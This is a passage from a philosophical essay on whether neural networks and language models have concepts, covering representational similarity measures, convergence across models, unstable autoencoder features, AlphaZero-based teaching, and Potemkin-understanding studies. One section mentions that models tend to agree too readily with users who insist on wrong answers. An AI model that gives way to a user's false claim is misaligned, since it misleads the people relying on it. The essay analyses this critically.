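Each distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the two items' coordinates. In the three-unit network, the distance between the dog and the teapot is √(5² + 2² + 14²) = 15. Every distance in the three-unit network is three times the corresponding distance in the two-unit network, so the correlation is 1. By this measure, the networks represent the three items in the same way, although their coordinates are very different.

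If the distances in another network were 9, 15 and 12, in the same order, their correlation with the two-unit network's distances would be 0.5. But we could raise it to 1 by matching each network's dog with the other's cat. Laakso and Cottrell rule this out by labelling each point with the input that produced it. So their method relies on what causes each state as well as on the distances between states.

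They tried it on small networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Some networks received twelve measurements of the light from each sample. Others received the same measurements in a different code, like a species with different sense organs. Correlations were above 0.87 between networks that used the same code but started from different random weights, and above 0.8 between networks that used different codes. In a second experiment, networks with three to ten units in the middle layer had an average correlation of about 0.93 when they used the same code. Networks with one or two units failed to learn the task, so the two-unit network in the table is only an illustration.

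One of the codes gave only each sample's number in the list, from 001 to 627, and no measurements. Networks could learn from it because the list was in colour order, beginning with 115 reds and 120 yellows. In the second experiment, these networks correlated at only about 0.3 with those given measurements, which Laakso and Cottrell attributed to shorter training. Even a high correlation would have been hard to interpret. A network that responds to list numbers may sort the samples correctly, but it is doubtful whether it represents their colours. Training also pushed all the networks towards the same five answers, which by itself tends to group samples that share an answer.

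### What matching distances leave out

Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, replied that this explained how brains with different numbers of neurons can be in similar states, but not how people with different beliefs can have similar concepts, which was their question. Suppose your semantic space has three dimensions, for hardness, colour and weight. Your neighbour's space has the same three, and rocks are in the same place on all of them, but it also has a dimension for how alive things are, on which she ranks rocks above turtles. It seems wrong to say that you and she share the concept ROCK just because your space fits inside hers.

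This is a good objection to Churchland, who suggested comparing shapes within the part of the larger space that has as many dimensions as the smaller one. It works less well against Laakso and Cottrell, because they measure distances in the whole space. Rocks would be closer to animals in your neighbour's space than in yours, so the correlation would fall. But the measure has no threshold below which the two of you would count as having different concepts.

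Fodor and Lepore also asked what gives a dimension its meaning. If a dimension stands for redness because red things affect it, then a point in the space could presumably stand for dogs because dogs cause it, and its position wouldn't be needed to explain its content. Churchland could say that causes fix the meaning of a few dimensions and positions fix the remaining meanings, but he would have to explain why causes are enough for redness and not for dogs.

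Reference raises a simpler problem. Any three things with suitable similarities, including three cars, could form the triangle in the table. A perfect match across thousands of items is unlikely to be a coincidence, but even then the networks might refer to different things. Suppose people on Putnam's Twin Earth, where XYZ takes the place of water, had written exactly the same texts as people here. A network trained on their texts from the same starting weights would have the same distances as one trained on ours. Yet if the Twin Earth network's states for "water" refer to anything outside language, they presumably refer to XYZ. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a related criticism of current research, that finding similar internal structures in different models doesn't establish what those structures represent.

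In *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, Shea (2003) develops Churchland's proposal to deal with part of this problem. He holds that clusters of points carry content, and that a network's inputs and outputs help determine which content they carry. That would presumably distinguish a network that responds to light from one that responds to list numbers. But Shea says his approach can't account for conceptual representation, so even a sympathetic version of Churchland's idea may explain only something simpler than concepts.

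### Are large models converging?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) claimed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. Photographs and sentences are like different shadows of one world, and a network that learns enough from either should end up representing that world. Huh and colleagues also argued that the more tasks a network must perform, the fewer representations will work for all of them.

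Huh and colleagues compared networks by checking how far each picture had the same nearest neighbours in both. Suppose the three pictures closest to a picture of a cat show a dog, a fox and a rabbit in one network, and a dog, a fox and a mouse in another. The networks share two neighbours out of three, so they score 0.67 for that picture, and the overall score is the average for all the pictures. Among 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks were more alike. To compare vision models with language models, they gave pictures from Wikipedia to the vision models and the captions to the language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those in the vision models.

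The trend was clear, but the scores were low. The best language models reached about 0.16 out of a possible 1, so most of the neighbours were different. That is still well above chance, since two unrelated networks would score about 0.01 with ten neighbours and about a thousand pictures. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 indicates weak agreement or strong agreement with a lot of noise.

Some other measures had shown more convergence, but Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that much of it resulted from the models' size. Measures of overall similarity tend to give wider networks higher scores even if the networks are unrelated. Deeper networks also tend to score higher, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. With two 12-layer networks, there are 144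 chances of a high score, and with two 48-layer networks there are 2,304.

To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items many times, so that a picture of a cat, say, was paired with a caption about a bridge. They counted only similarity that exceeded what the shuffled items produced. The convergence in overall structure then largely disappeared. Vision and language models still overlapped significantly in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were.

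That is awkward for Churchland, because positions in his sense depend on distances. It fits the more modest view that different networks tend to group the same things together. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that there is no consensus about what the networks would be converging on, and that the models alone are unlikely to explain the agreement, since it also depends on the data researchers run through them.

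In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues got a more striking result with text embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They trained a network to translate one model's vectors into another's without showing it both models' vectors for the same text. Training favoured translations that were statistically hard to tell from the second model's own vectors and that could be translated back into the originals. In the best cases, the translations had a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the correct vectors, where 1 means the same direction. In one test, the translations also correctly matched more than 8,000 shuffled vectors.

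With only a cat, a dog and a teapot, the pairing that made the distances agree best could be wrong, but Jha and colleagues had thousands of texts and could find the right pairing from the overall pattern. *Representing Beauty* (2025) points out that this requires the models to share more than their nearest neighbours. The result doesn't contradict Gröger and colleagues, who compared models of pictures with models of text. But the "right" pairing here is between two vectors for the same text, so the method would translate just as well between a model from Earth and one from Twin Earth.

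### Features that change with the random seed

If sparse autoencoders found a network's concepts, two autoencoders trained on the same network should find the same ones. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose tested this by training autoencoders on the same layer of Llama 3 8B with the same data, changing only the random *seed*, which sets the initial weights. When each autoencoder had about 131,000 features, only about 30% of the features occurred in both. Autoencoders that penalise the total strength of their features were more consistent across seeds than a newer kind that keeps a fixed number of the strongest features.

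Paulo and Belrose's finding shows that a list of autoencoder features is a poor inventory of a model's concepts, since a different list would have described the same activations about as well. *From Found to Designed* infers from the finding that much of the conceptual structure researchers recover belongs to individual models. This doesn't follow, because Paulo and Belrose used the same model each time, and two models could share all their concepts and still give different lists of features.

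Gleb Gerasimov and colleagues followed this up in 2026 in a paper called *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. *From Found to Designed* reports their finding that the features that do recur are mostly in a fairly small group that matters to how the model works. The title points to a further possibility, which two dimensions are enough to illustrate. One autoencoder might have features in the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another in the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). They have no feature in common, but both can describe every point in the plane. The first describes (1, 1) as one unit of each of its features, and the second as 1.4 units of one and 0.2 of the other:

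1.4 × (0.8, 0.6) + 0.2 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (1, 1)

If this happens often, it may be a mistake to ask which single direction in a network is its concept of whales. Several directions together could function as the concept, and there may be nothing in the network that makes one way of dividing them up better than another.

### Networks and people

Neuroscientists face Fodor and Lepore's question whenever they compare a brain with a computer model, because they don't know which unit in the model corresponds to which recording from the brain. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, proposed much the same solution as Laakso and Cottrell, and it has become a standard method. But studies using it have produced conflicting findings about how closely artificial networks resemble the primate visual system. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that such conflicts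 could arise because researchers infer from a high similarity score that two systems work the same way.

Researchers can also use the method to compare networks with human perception. Williams describes a study by Mostafa Abdou and colleagues, who gave language models the names of colours and compared the distances between the resulting activations with the distances in a standard colour space based on human vision. The match was modest but statistically significant. The models had learned only from text, never from anything like Laakso and Cottrell's measurements of light. Williams warns that the match might be indirect, because the activations may reflect patterns in how people use colour words, which in turn reflect the colours.

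In 2025 Changde Du and colleagues asked versions of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to pick the odd one out of three objects, and collected 4.7 million answers about 1,854 objects. They then placed the objects in a 66-dimensional space so that their positions best predicted the answers. The objects formed groups much like those in people's judgements, and the researchers could interpret many of the dimensions, for example as relating to animals or food. Also in 2025, Qihui Xu and colleagues compared models' ratings of about 4,400 words with people's. The ratings agreed best on features that don't depend on the senses, less well on sensory features, and worst on features related to moving one's body. The word "flower" probably means something to people partly because they have smelled and picked flowers.

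A third study from that year, by Chen Shani and colleagues, compared models with people using classic experiments on how people sort things, which covered 1,049 items in 34 categories. The models grouped the items into broad categories much as people do, but the distances in the models were a poor match for people's judgements of typicality, such as that a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is. Newer models may do better, and training can make a difference. *From Found to Designed* cites work from 2026 in which researchers trained models to predict a meaning that several wordings share, instead of one particular word, and reports that this improved the models' agreement with people.

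It is unclear what these agreements and disagreements show about concepts. Someone who thinks penguins are just as typical of birds as robins are still has the concept BIRD. Fodor would say that the studies compare beliefs about birds, or how those beliefs are stored, and that people and models could share the concept whatever the results. On Churchland's view, a mismatch in typicality is a difference in the concept itself. But people also differ from one another in this way, so he would have to accept that they share their concepts only approximately.

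### Teaching a concept that has no name

These studies all compare what networks and people have already learned separately. In a 2025 paper, Lisa Schut and colleagues tested whether people could learn something new from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying any human games. They searched its activations for directions that separate the sequences of moves it selected from worse ones it had evaluated. They treated each direction as a possible concept, meaning a unit of knowledge useful for a task.

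They kept only directions that passed two tests. The first was whether a direction was teachable. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions in which the direction was prominent. The direction passed if the weaker version then chose the stronger version's moves in new positions of the same kind more often than it did when trained on unrelated positions. The second test was whether the direction was new to people. It passed if they could reconstruct it more easily from activations on AlphaZero's own games than from activations on games between human experts.

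Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles based on the directions that were left. They next saw the moves AlphaZero preferred in those puzzles, then tried new puzzles based on the same directions. Nobody named or explained what they were supposed to learn. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first ones. The sample was very small, however. There was also no comparison group that studied other strong moves, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to AlphaZero's style.

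If the grandmasters did learn what the researchers hoped they would, this looks like a counterexample to Bennett and Hacker's view that having a concept means having mastered the use of a word. Bennett and Hacker could reply that the grandmasters gained only a skill, as a dog can learn to recognise cats. But a grandmaster can presumably do more with what she has learned. Before anyone has named the idea, she can wonder whether it would work with fewer pieces on the board, or deny that a certain position is an example of it. If she thinks of it as "the idea in those puzzles", she has words for it, but she found them only after she had grasped the idea.

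The grandmasters may instead have combined concepts they already had, such as sacrifice and control over part of the board. In that case, they learned a new combination, and its lack of a name is less remarkable, since most combinations of concepts have no word for them. The puzzles can't show whether the grandmasters did this or learned a concept that isn't built from others.

It is harder to say whether the grandmasters now share a concept with AlphaZero. On the ability view, sharing one would partly consist of choosing the same moves for the same sort of reason. On the representational view, the grandmasters would need an inner representation with the same content as AlphaZero's direction, and nobody has looked for that. Their agreement with AlphaZero also covers a limited number of puzzles, so they could be following a different rule that happens to give the same moves, just as quus gives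 the same answers as plus for small numbers.

Successful teaching doesn't show that the teacher has the concept either. A child who watches a machine sort coins through holes of different sizes may notice what the coins in each tray have in common and so learn to think about their diameters, even though the machine doesn't think about them. AlphaZero is far more complicated, and its direction summarises something useful about a great many positions. But the grandmasters could have formed a concept from examples selected by a network that lacked it. Before crediting AlphaZero with the concept, we would want to know whether it can use the direction for anything besides evaluating positions and choosing moves.

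## Can a network be credited with a concept on its behaviour alone?

AlphaZero can only evaluate positions and choose moves, but a language model can also talk about what it is doing. If asked what a haiku is, it will probably describe a poem of three lines with five, seven and five syllables. On the ability view, giving a good definition counts towards having the concept HAIKU, but one ability is not enough.

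PRIME NUMBER is a convenient example, because nobody disputes which numbers are prime. Someone who has the concept should be able to do most of the following:

- *Define it*: a prime is a whole number greater than 1 that only 1 and itself divide exactly.
- *Sort cases*: 97 is prime, but 91 isn't, because 7 × 13 = 91.
- *Produce instances*: 113 is a prime between 110 and 120.
- *Correct mistakes*: if a friend lists 57 as a prime, she can point out that 3 × 19 = 57.
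- *Draw inferences*: the product of two primes is never prime.
- *Do all this in unfamiliar settings*: 97 chairs won't fill several equal rows, unless each row has only one chair.

Similarly, a person who has the concept HAIKU can write a haiku about traffic, shorten a line that is too long, and infer that the whole poem has seventeen syllables.

We shouldn't have to see someone apply a concept correctly every time before crediting them with it. Few people can see at once that 1,003 is not prime (it is 17 × 59), but that doesn't mean they lack the concept of a prime number. If someone defined primes correctly and then said that 4 was prime, however, we would wonder whether she had understood the definition.

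### The Potemkin study

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, looked for failures of this kind. They argue that a few exam questions can show that a person understands a concept because people misunderstand concepts in only a few, regular ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables, for example, will define haiku wrongly and make the same mistake in every haiku she writes.

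They made this precise by treating an interpretation of a concept as a function f. It gives 1 to each valid string of text, such as a correct definition or a real haiku, and 0 to each invalid one. Let f* be the correct interpretation and F the set of interpretations that people might have. A *keystone* is a minimal set S of strings such that

if f is in F, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

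A person who gets the keystone right must therefore have the concept. But a model's interpretation may not belong to F, so the model could get the keystone right and still go wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a *potemkin*, after the fake villages of Russian legend. Similarly, a few easy sums are enough to show that a child means plus, but only because no child means quus.

They used definitions as keystones and tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it then had to use it:

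| Task | Example | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sort | Is this pair of words a slant rhyme? | about 28% |
| Produce | Write an example about friendship that uses dialogue and the word "gravity" | 40% |
| Edit | Complete a haiku that has a part missing | 40% |

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to write lines that followed it, and then recognised that its lines didn't rhyme.

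The published error rate for sorting is 0.55 because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the raw rate so that guessing would score 1. The LessWrong post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* argues that this makes the results look worse than they are. The post then halves the rates for all three tasks, although only the sorting rate had been doubled, and so understates the models' error rates for producing and editing.

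The post's other objections are stronger. Students often memorise definitions that they can't apply, so a correct definition is poor evidence of understanding even in people. Mancoridis and colleagues also didn't give the tasks to any people, so nobody knows how often people who can define these concepts would fail the tasks.

Some of the tasks also require much more than having the concept. In game theory, a model might have to invent a table of payoffs in which no number occurs twice and one player's best strategy is to choose the first action with a given probability. Gemini 2.0 Flash failed every time it had to produce an example in game theory, but only 18% of the time when the example was of a bias. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no mistakes when it produced or edited examples of biases, but it was wrong about 31% of the time when asked whether the writer of a Reddit post showed a certain bias.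 Those answers were marked against the majority view of three psychologists, and someone can have the concept of a bias but disagree with that majority about a stranger's post.

A second experiment avoids some of these problems. Nine models wrote examples and non-examples of each concept, and later judged which were which. On average, their answers were inconsistent about 11% of the time. The belief that the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables couldn't explain this, because someone who held it would write and judge haiku by the same wrong rule. GPT-4o was inconsistent in 32% of cases, but o3-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, was inconsistent in fewer than 2%. Some of the inconsistency may therefore have come from answering too quickly.

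### Results from 2026

Much stronger models have replaced the seven in the main study, and nobody seems to have published a repeat with newer ones. The closest follow-up, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026), extended the second experiment to ten models and 491 concepts. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which are no longer the newest. In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, and then answers it. Some models rewrote the question successfully but then chose another answer. Gemini 3 Pro gave consistent answers almost every time on several tests about examples and attributes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much less consistent on similar ones.

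A model can apply a concept consistently and still get it wrong. Mancoridis and Hitzig found that, across models, the more consistent ones were also more likely to repeat medical mistakes that doctors had identified. Within a single model, consistency didn't predict which concepts would cause trouble. With only ten models, the association could have many explanations, but the general point doesn't depend on it. A model that always put eight syllables in the middle line of a haiku would pass every test of consistency. Consistency suggests that a model is using a single concept throughout, but it doesn't show that the concept is HAIKU.

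Other tests compare models' answers with correct ones. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) made 1,600 new puzzles about 16 concepts, such as being inside something. Each puzzle shows three pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule, and the solver must apply the rule to ten new grids. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right overall, but 83% in puzzles about the centre of a grid and 33% in puzzles about counting. Every model got all ten grids right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. But a single wrong square made an answer wrong, so a model could count correctly and still fail. They also tested only models that anyone can download, and the best commercial models may do better.

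The gap between knowing and applying also appears with concepts such as BELIEF. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), a Llama model correctly answered 99.4% of questions about what characters in short stories knew or believed, but only 27.5% of questions about what they would do or whether their behaviour made sense. A model might say that a shopper doesn't know the crisps in a sealed tube are mouldy, then predict that she will complain about them before opening it. The researchers could close part of the gap by intervening, which matters for the ability view because someone who succeeds after a reminder already had the ability and failed to exercise it. On another test, one model did better on the questions that were supposed to be harder.

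Definitions are also harder for models than the figure of 94.2% suggests. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports that models detected when a definition put a term in the wrong context, but sometimes rejected correct definitions. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had one copy of a model repeatedly look for counterexamples to a definition while another copy repaired it, for 20 concepts. The definitions got longer but no more accurate, and a model acting as judge accepted about twice as many of the counterexamples as human experts did. These results are weak evidence that the models lacked the concepts, because philosophers all have the concept KNOWLEDGE and have spent decades repairing definitions of it without agreeing on one.

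### Could inferences be enough?

A model that passed every test for HAIKU would still never have heard a poem or enjoyed one. According to *inferentialism*, which the American philosophers Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom developed, this may not matter, because a word expresses a concept through its place in a network of inferences. Brandom imagines a parrot that squawks "red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot sorts things as well as a person does, but it lacks the concept RED because it can't infer that a red thing is coloured, or that it isn't green.

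One can turn this into an argument about language models:

1. The parrot shows that responding to red things is not enough for having the concept RED.
2. It isn't necessary either. A woman blind from birth can know that red is a colour, that ripe tomatoes are red and that drivers stop at red lights.
3. What she has and the parrot lacks is mastery of the inferences that involve "red".
4. So mastering these inferences is enough for having the concept.
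5. A language model could master them without perceiving or feeling anything.

The fourth step doesn't follow from the third, because the blind woman has more than the inferences. She can feel that a tomato is ripe, and she lives among people who can tell her what is red. Brandom himself doesn't think inferences between sentences are enough for every concept. For RED, he also counts the circumstances in which people apply the word without inference, such as when they see a tomato.

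The argument works much better for PRIME NUMBER. Nobody has seen a number, and no feeling is relevant to whether 97 is prime. If a model could draw all the inferences a mathematician draws about primes, it is hard to say what else it would need to have the concept.

HAIKU is somewhere in between, because syllables are sounds. A model that receives only text has to work out how many syllables a word has from the way people write and discuss it. A deaf poet could do this with a dictionary, and if she sometimes miscounted, we would suspect an error in the dictionary or her arithmetic before concluding that she didn't know what a haiku was. Some of the models' failures with rhyme and metre may likewise come from wrong information about sounds or from miscounting, rather than from lacking the concept.

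Concepts of emotions are the hardest case for the argument. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) reports that when 21 models listed properties of abstract concepts, they mentioned inner states less often than people do, and that larger models did no better. An inferentialist can answer that this test measures which properties a model lists first. A model that doesn't mention sadness when it describes grief may still infer that someone who is grieving is sad.

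*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects more broadly that a model's "concepts" are only clusters that reflect how words are distributed in its training data. This is mainly a claim about where the model's abilities come from, and it doesn't settle whether the model can draw the right inferences.

### Taking part in a practice

Perhaps a thinker must do more than draw the right inferences to have a concept. Dummett distinguished between what entitles a speaker to say something and what she commits herself to by saying it. If Nora has counted the syllables in Sam's poem and found five, seven and five, she is entitled to call it a haiku. Calling it a haiku commits her to its having seventeen syllables. If Sam then counts six in the last line, she must either take back what she said or find a mistake in his count. Brandom built on this distinction.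 He argued that using the word "haiku" means taking part in a practice in which people hold one another to what they have said.

A deployed model meets some of these conditions. People judge whether its statements are right or wrong, both during training and afterwards. Beckmann and Queloz note that some philosophers think this is enough for there to be correct and incorrect uses of a concept. But we can also say that the parrot is wrong when it squawks "red" at a lime, so being judged by others can't be enough for having a concept. The model's use of a public language helps its case more, because it means Wittgenstein's objection to a private language doesn't apply. A model that calls 91 prime is wrong even if nothing in the model registers the mistake.

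A model can also respond to correction. If a user points out that a line is too long, it can usually write a shorter one. But unless the developer stores the correction somewhere or trains the model again, it may make the same mistake in its next conversation. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) lists this lack of persistent learning during use among the main differences between models and people. Forgetting corrections need not mean that the model lacks the concept, because someone with severe amnesia who forgets every correction within an hour can still know what a haiku is.

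A better test is to tell the model it is wrong when it is right. If Nora insists that 91 is prime, a speaker who has the concept should disagree and mention 7 × 13. A model that accepts whatever the user says isn't following a rule about primes. Models tend to agree with people too readily, and Mancoridis and colleagues guarded against a similar tendency when they used models to grade answers. They included answers with deliberate errors, so that a model couldn't do well by approving everything.

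Commitment is the hardest condition for a model to meet. If Nora keeps saying false things about primes, people will stop trusting her, and if she tells Sam one thing and her teacher the opposite, she will have to explain herself. A model may tell two users contradictory things at the same moment, and neither user will find out. It isn't even clear whether the commitment would belong to a single conversation, the model, or the company that runs it.

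This is a good reason to doubt that models make assertions in the full sense, but a weaker reason to deny that they have concepts. A novelist uses the concept HAIKU in sentences she isn't committed to, and a notorious liar whom nobody holds to anything can still have the concept PRIME NUMBER. Dummett could reply that they both acquired their concepts by taking part in the practice. But then the requirement is about how a thinker came to have a concept, and a model's training also involved people correcting it. It is unclear whether that counts as taking part, because the model had no choice about which corrections to accept.

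### Memorised answers

A program could pass many tests for PRIME NUMBER without understanding primes. Suppose it stores the 168 primes below 1,000 and calls any number above 1,000 prime unless it ends in 5 or an even digit. It will be right about every number up to 1,000 but will wrongly call 1,003 prime. Nobody who tested it only on numbers up to 1,000 could distinguish it from someone who had the concept. Block's conversation machine applies the same method to conversation, storing replies to everything that anyone might type in an hour.

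This program would fail a test that Descartes proposed for machines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* explains that he thought a machine might utter words in response to certain stimuli, but he didn't think it could use them appropriately in the indefinitely varied circumstances that people can respond to. He took the ability to do this as evidence of reason. Nobody can test a model in every circumstance, but testers can choose questions that it is unlikely to have seen. A model's definition of a haiku is weak evidence that it has the concept, because thousands of web pages define the term. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore took some of their examples from poetry competitions held after the models' training data ended, and Mondorf and colleagues wrote programs that generate new puzzles.

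Memory and competence can also exist in the same network. Beckmann and Queloz describe an effect called *grokking*, in which a network seems for a long time only to memorise its training examples, then abruptly starts getting new examples right as well. The network usually becomes simpler inside when this happens, as if one rule had replaced a long list. It performs equally well on its training examples before and after the change, so testing it on those alone would not reveal the difference. Beckmann and Queloz think language models keep mechanisms of both kinds, so a model might answer one question about primes from memory and the next by working it out.

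### What internal evidence adds

Looking inside a system can help to predict where its abilities will fail. Someone who opened the prime program and found that its list ends at 997 could predict its first mistake without testing any numbers. She could also predict that its later mistakes will be the numbers that end in 1, 3, 7 or 9 and are not prime. A tester could discover the failure by trying 1,003, but only if she thought to try a number that large.

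Researchers can't yet read language models so easily, but they have made a start. In *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026), a model's internal states predicted how it would judge a sentence before it had given any answer. Mondorf and colleagues also looked at their models' internal states, where puzzles were grouped by what the solver had to do, such as recolour, remove or move objects, and not by the intended concept. A person could name the intended concept from the puzzles about 97% of the time. The grouping suggests that, for a model that has learned to recolour whatever is inside a box, recolouring whatever is above a line should be easier than removing whatever is inside a box, though they didn't test this. A person who relied on the concept INSIDE might find the removal task easier.

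An ability theorist can accept all of this and say that it is evidence about what causes an ability, not about what having the concept consists in. A doctor who scans a runner's knee might predict that the runner won't finish a marathon. But being able to run a marathon doesn't consist in having a certain kind of knee, and someone with an artificial knee might run one. Similarly, the list that ends at 997 explains why the program can't recognise larger primes, but the program lacks the concept because it can't recognise them. On this view, two networks that found primes by different methods would both have the concept if they could both do everything on the list of abilities.

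This reply doesn't cover Block's machine, because that machine may differ from a person only internally. But nobody could build it, and a real network can't store an answer for every possible input. There are 9 × 10¹⁹ twenty-digit numbers, so if a model correctly sorted a large random sample of them into primes and non-primes without outside help, we could be sure it hadn't memorised the answers.

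A short computer program can pass that test too, and few people would say it has the concept PRIME NUMBER. The ability theorist can explain why without looking inside the program, by pointing out that it can't say what a prime is, correct someone's mistake, or relate primes to rows of chairs.
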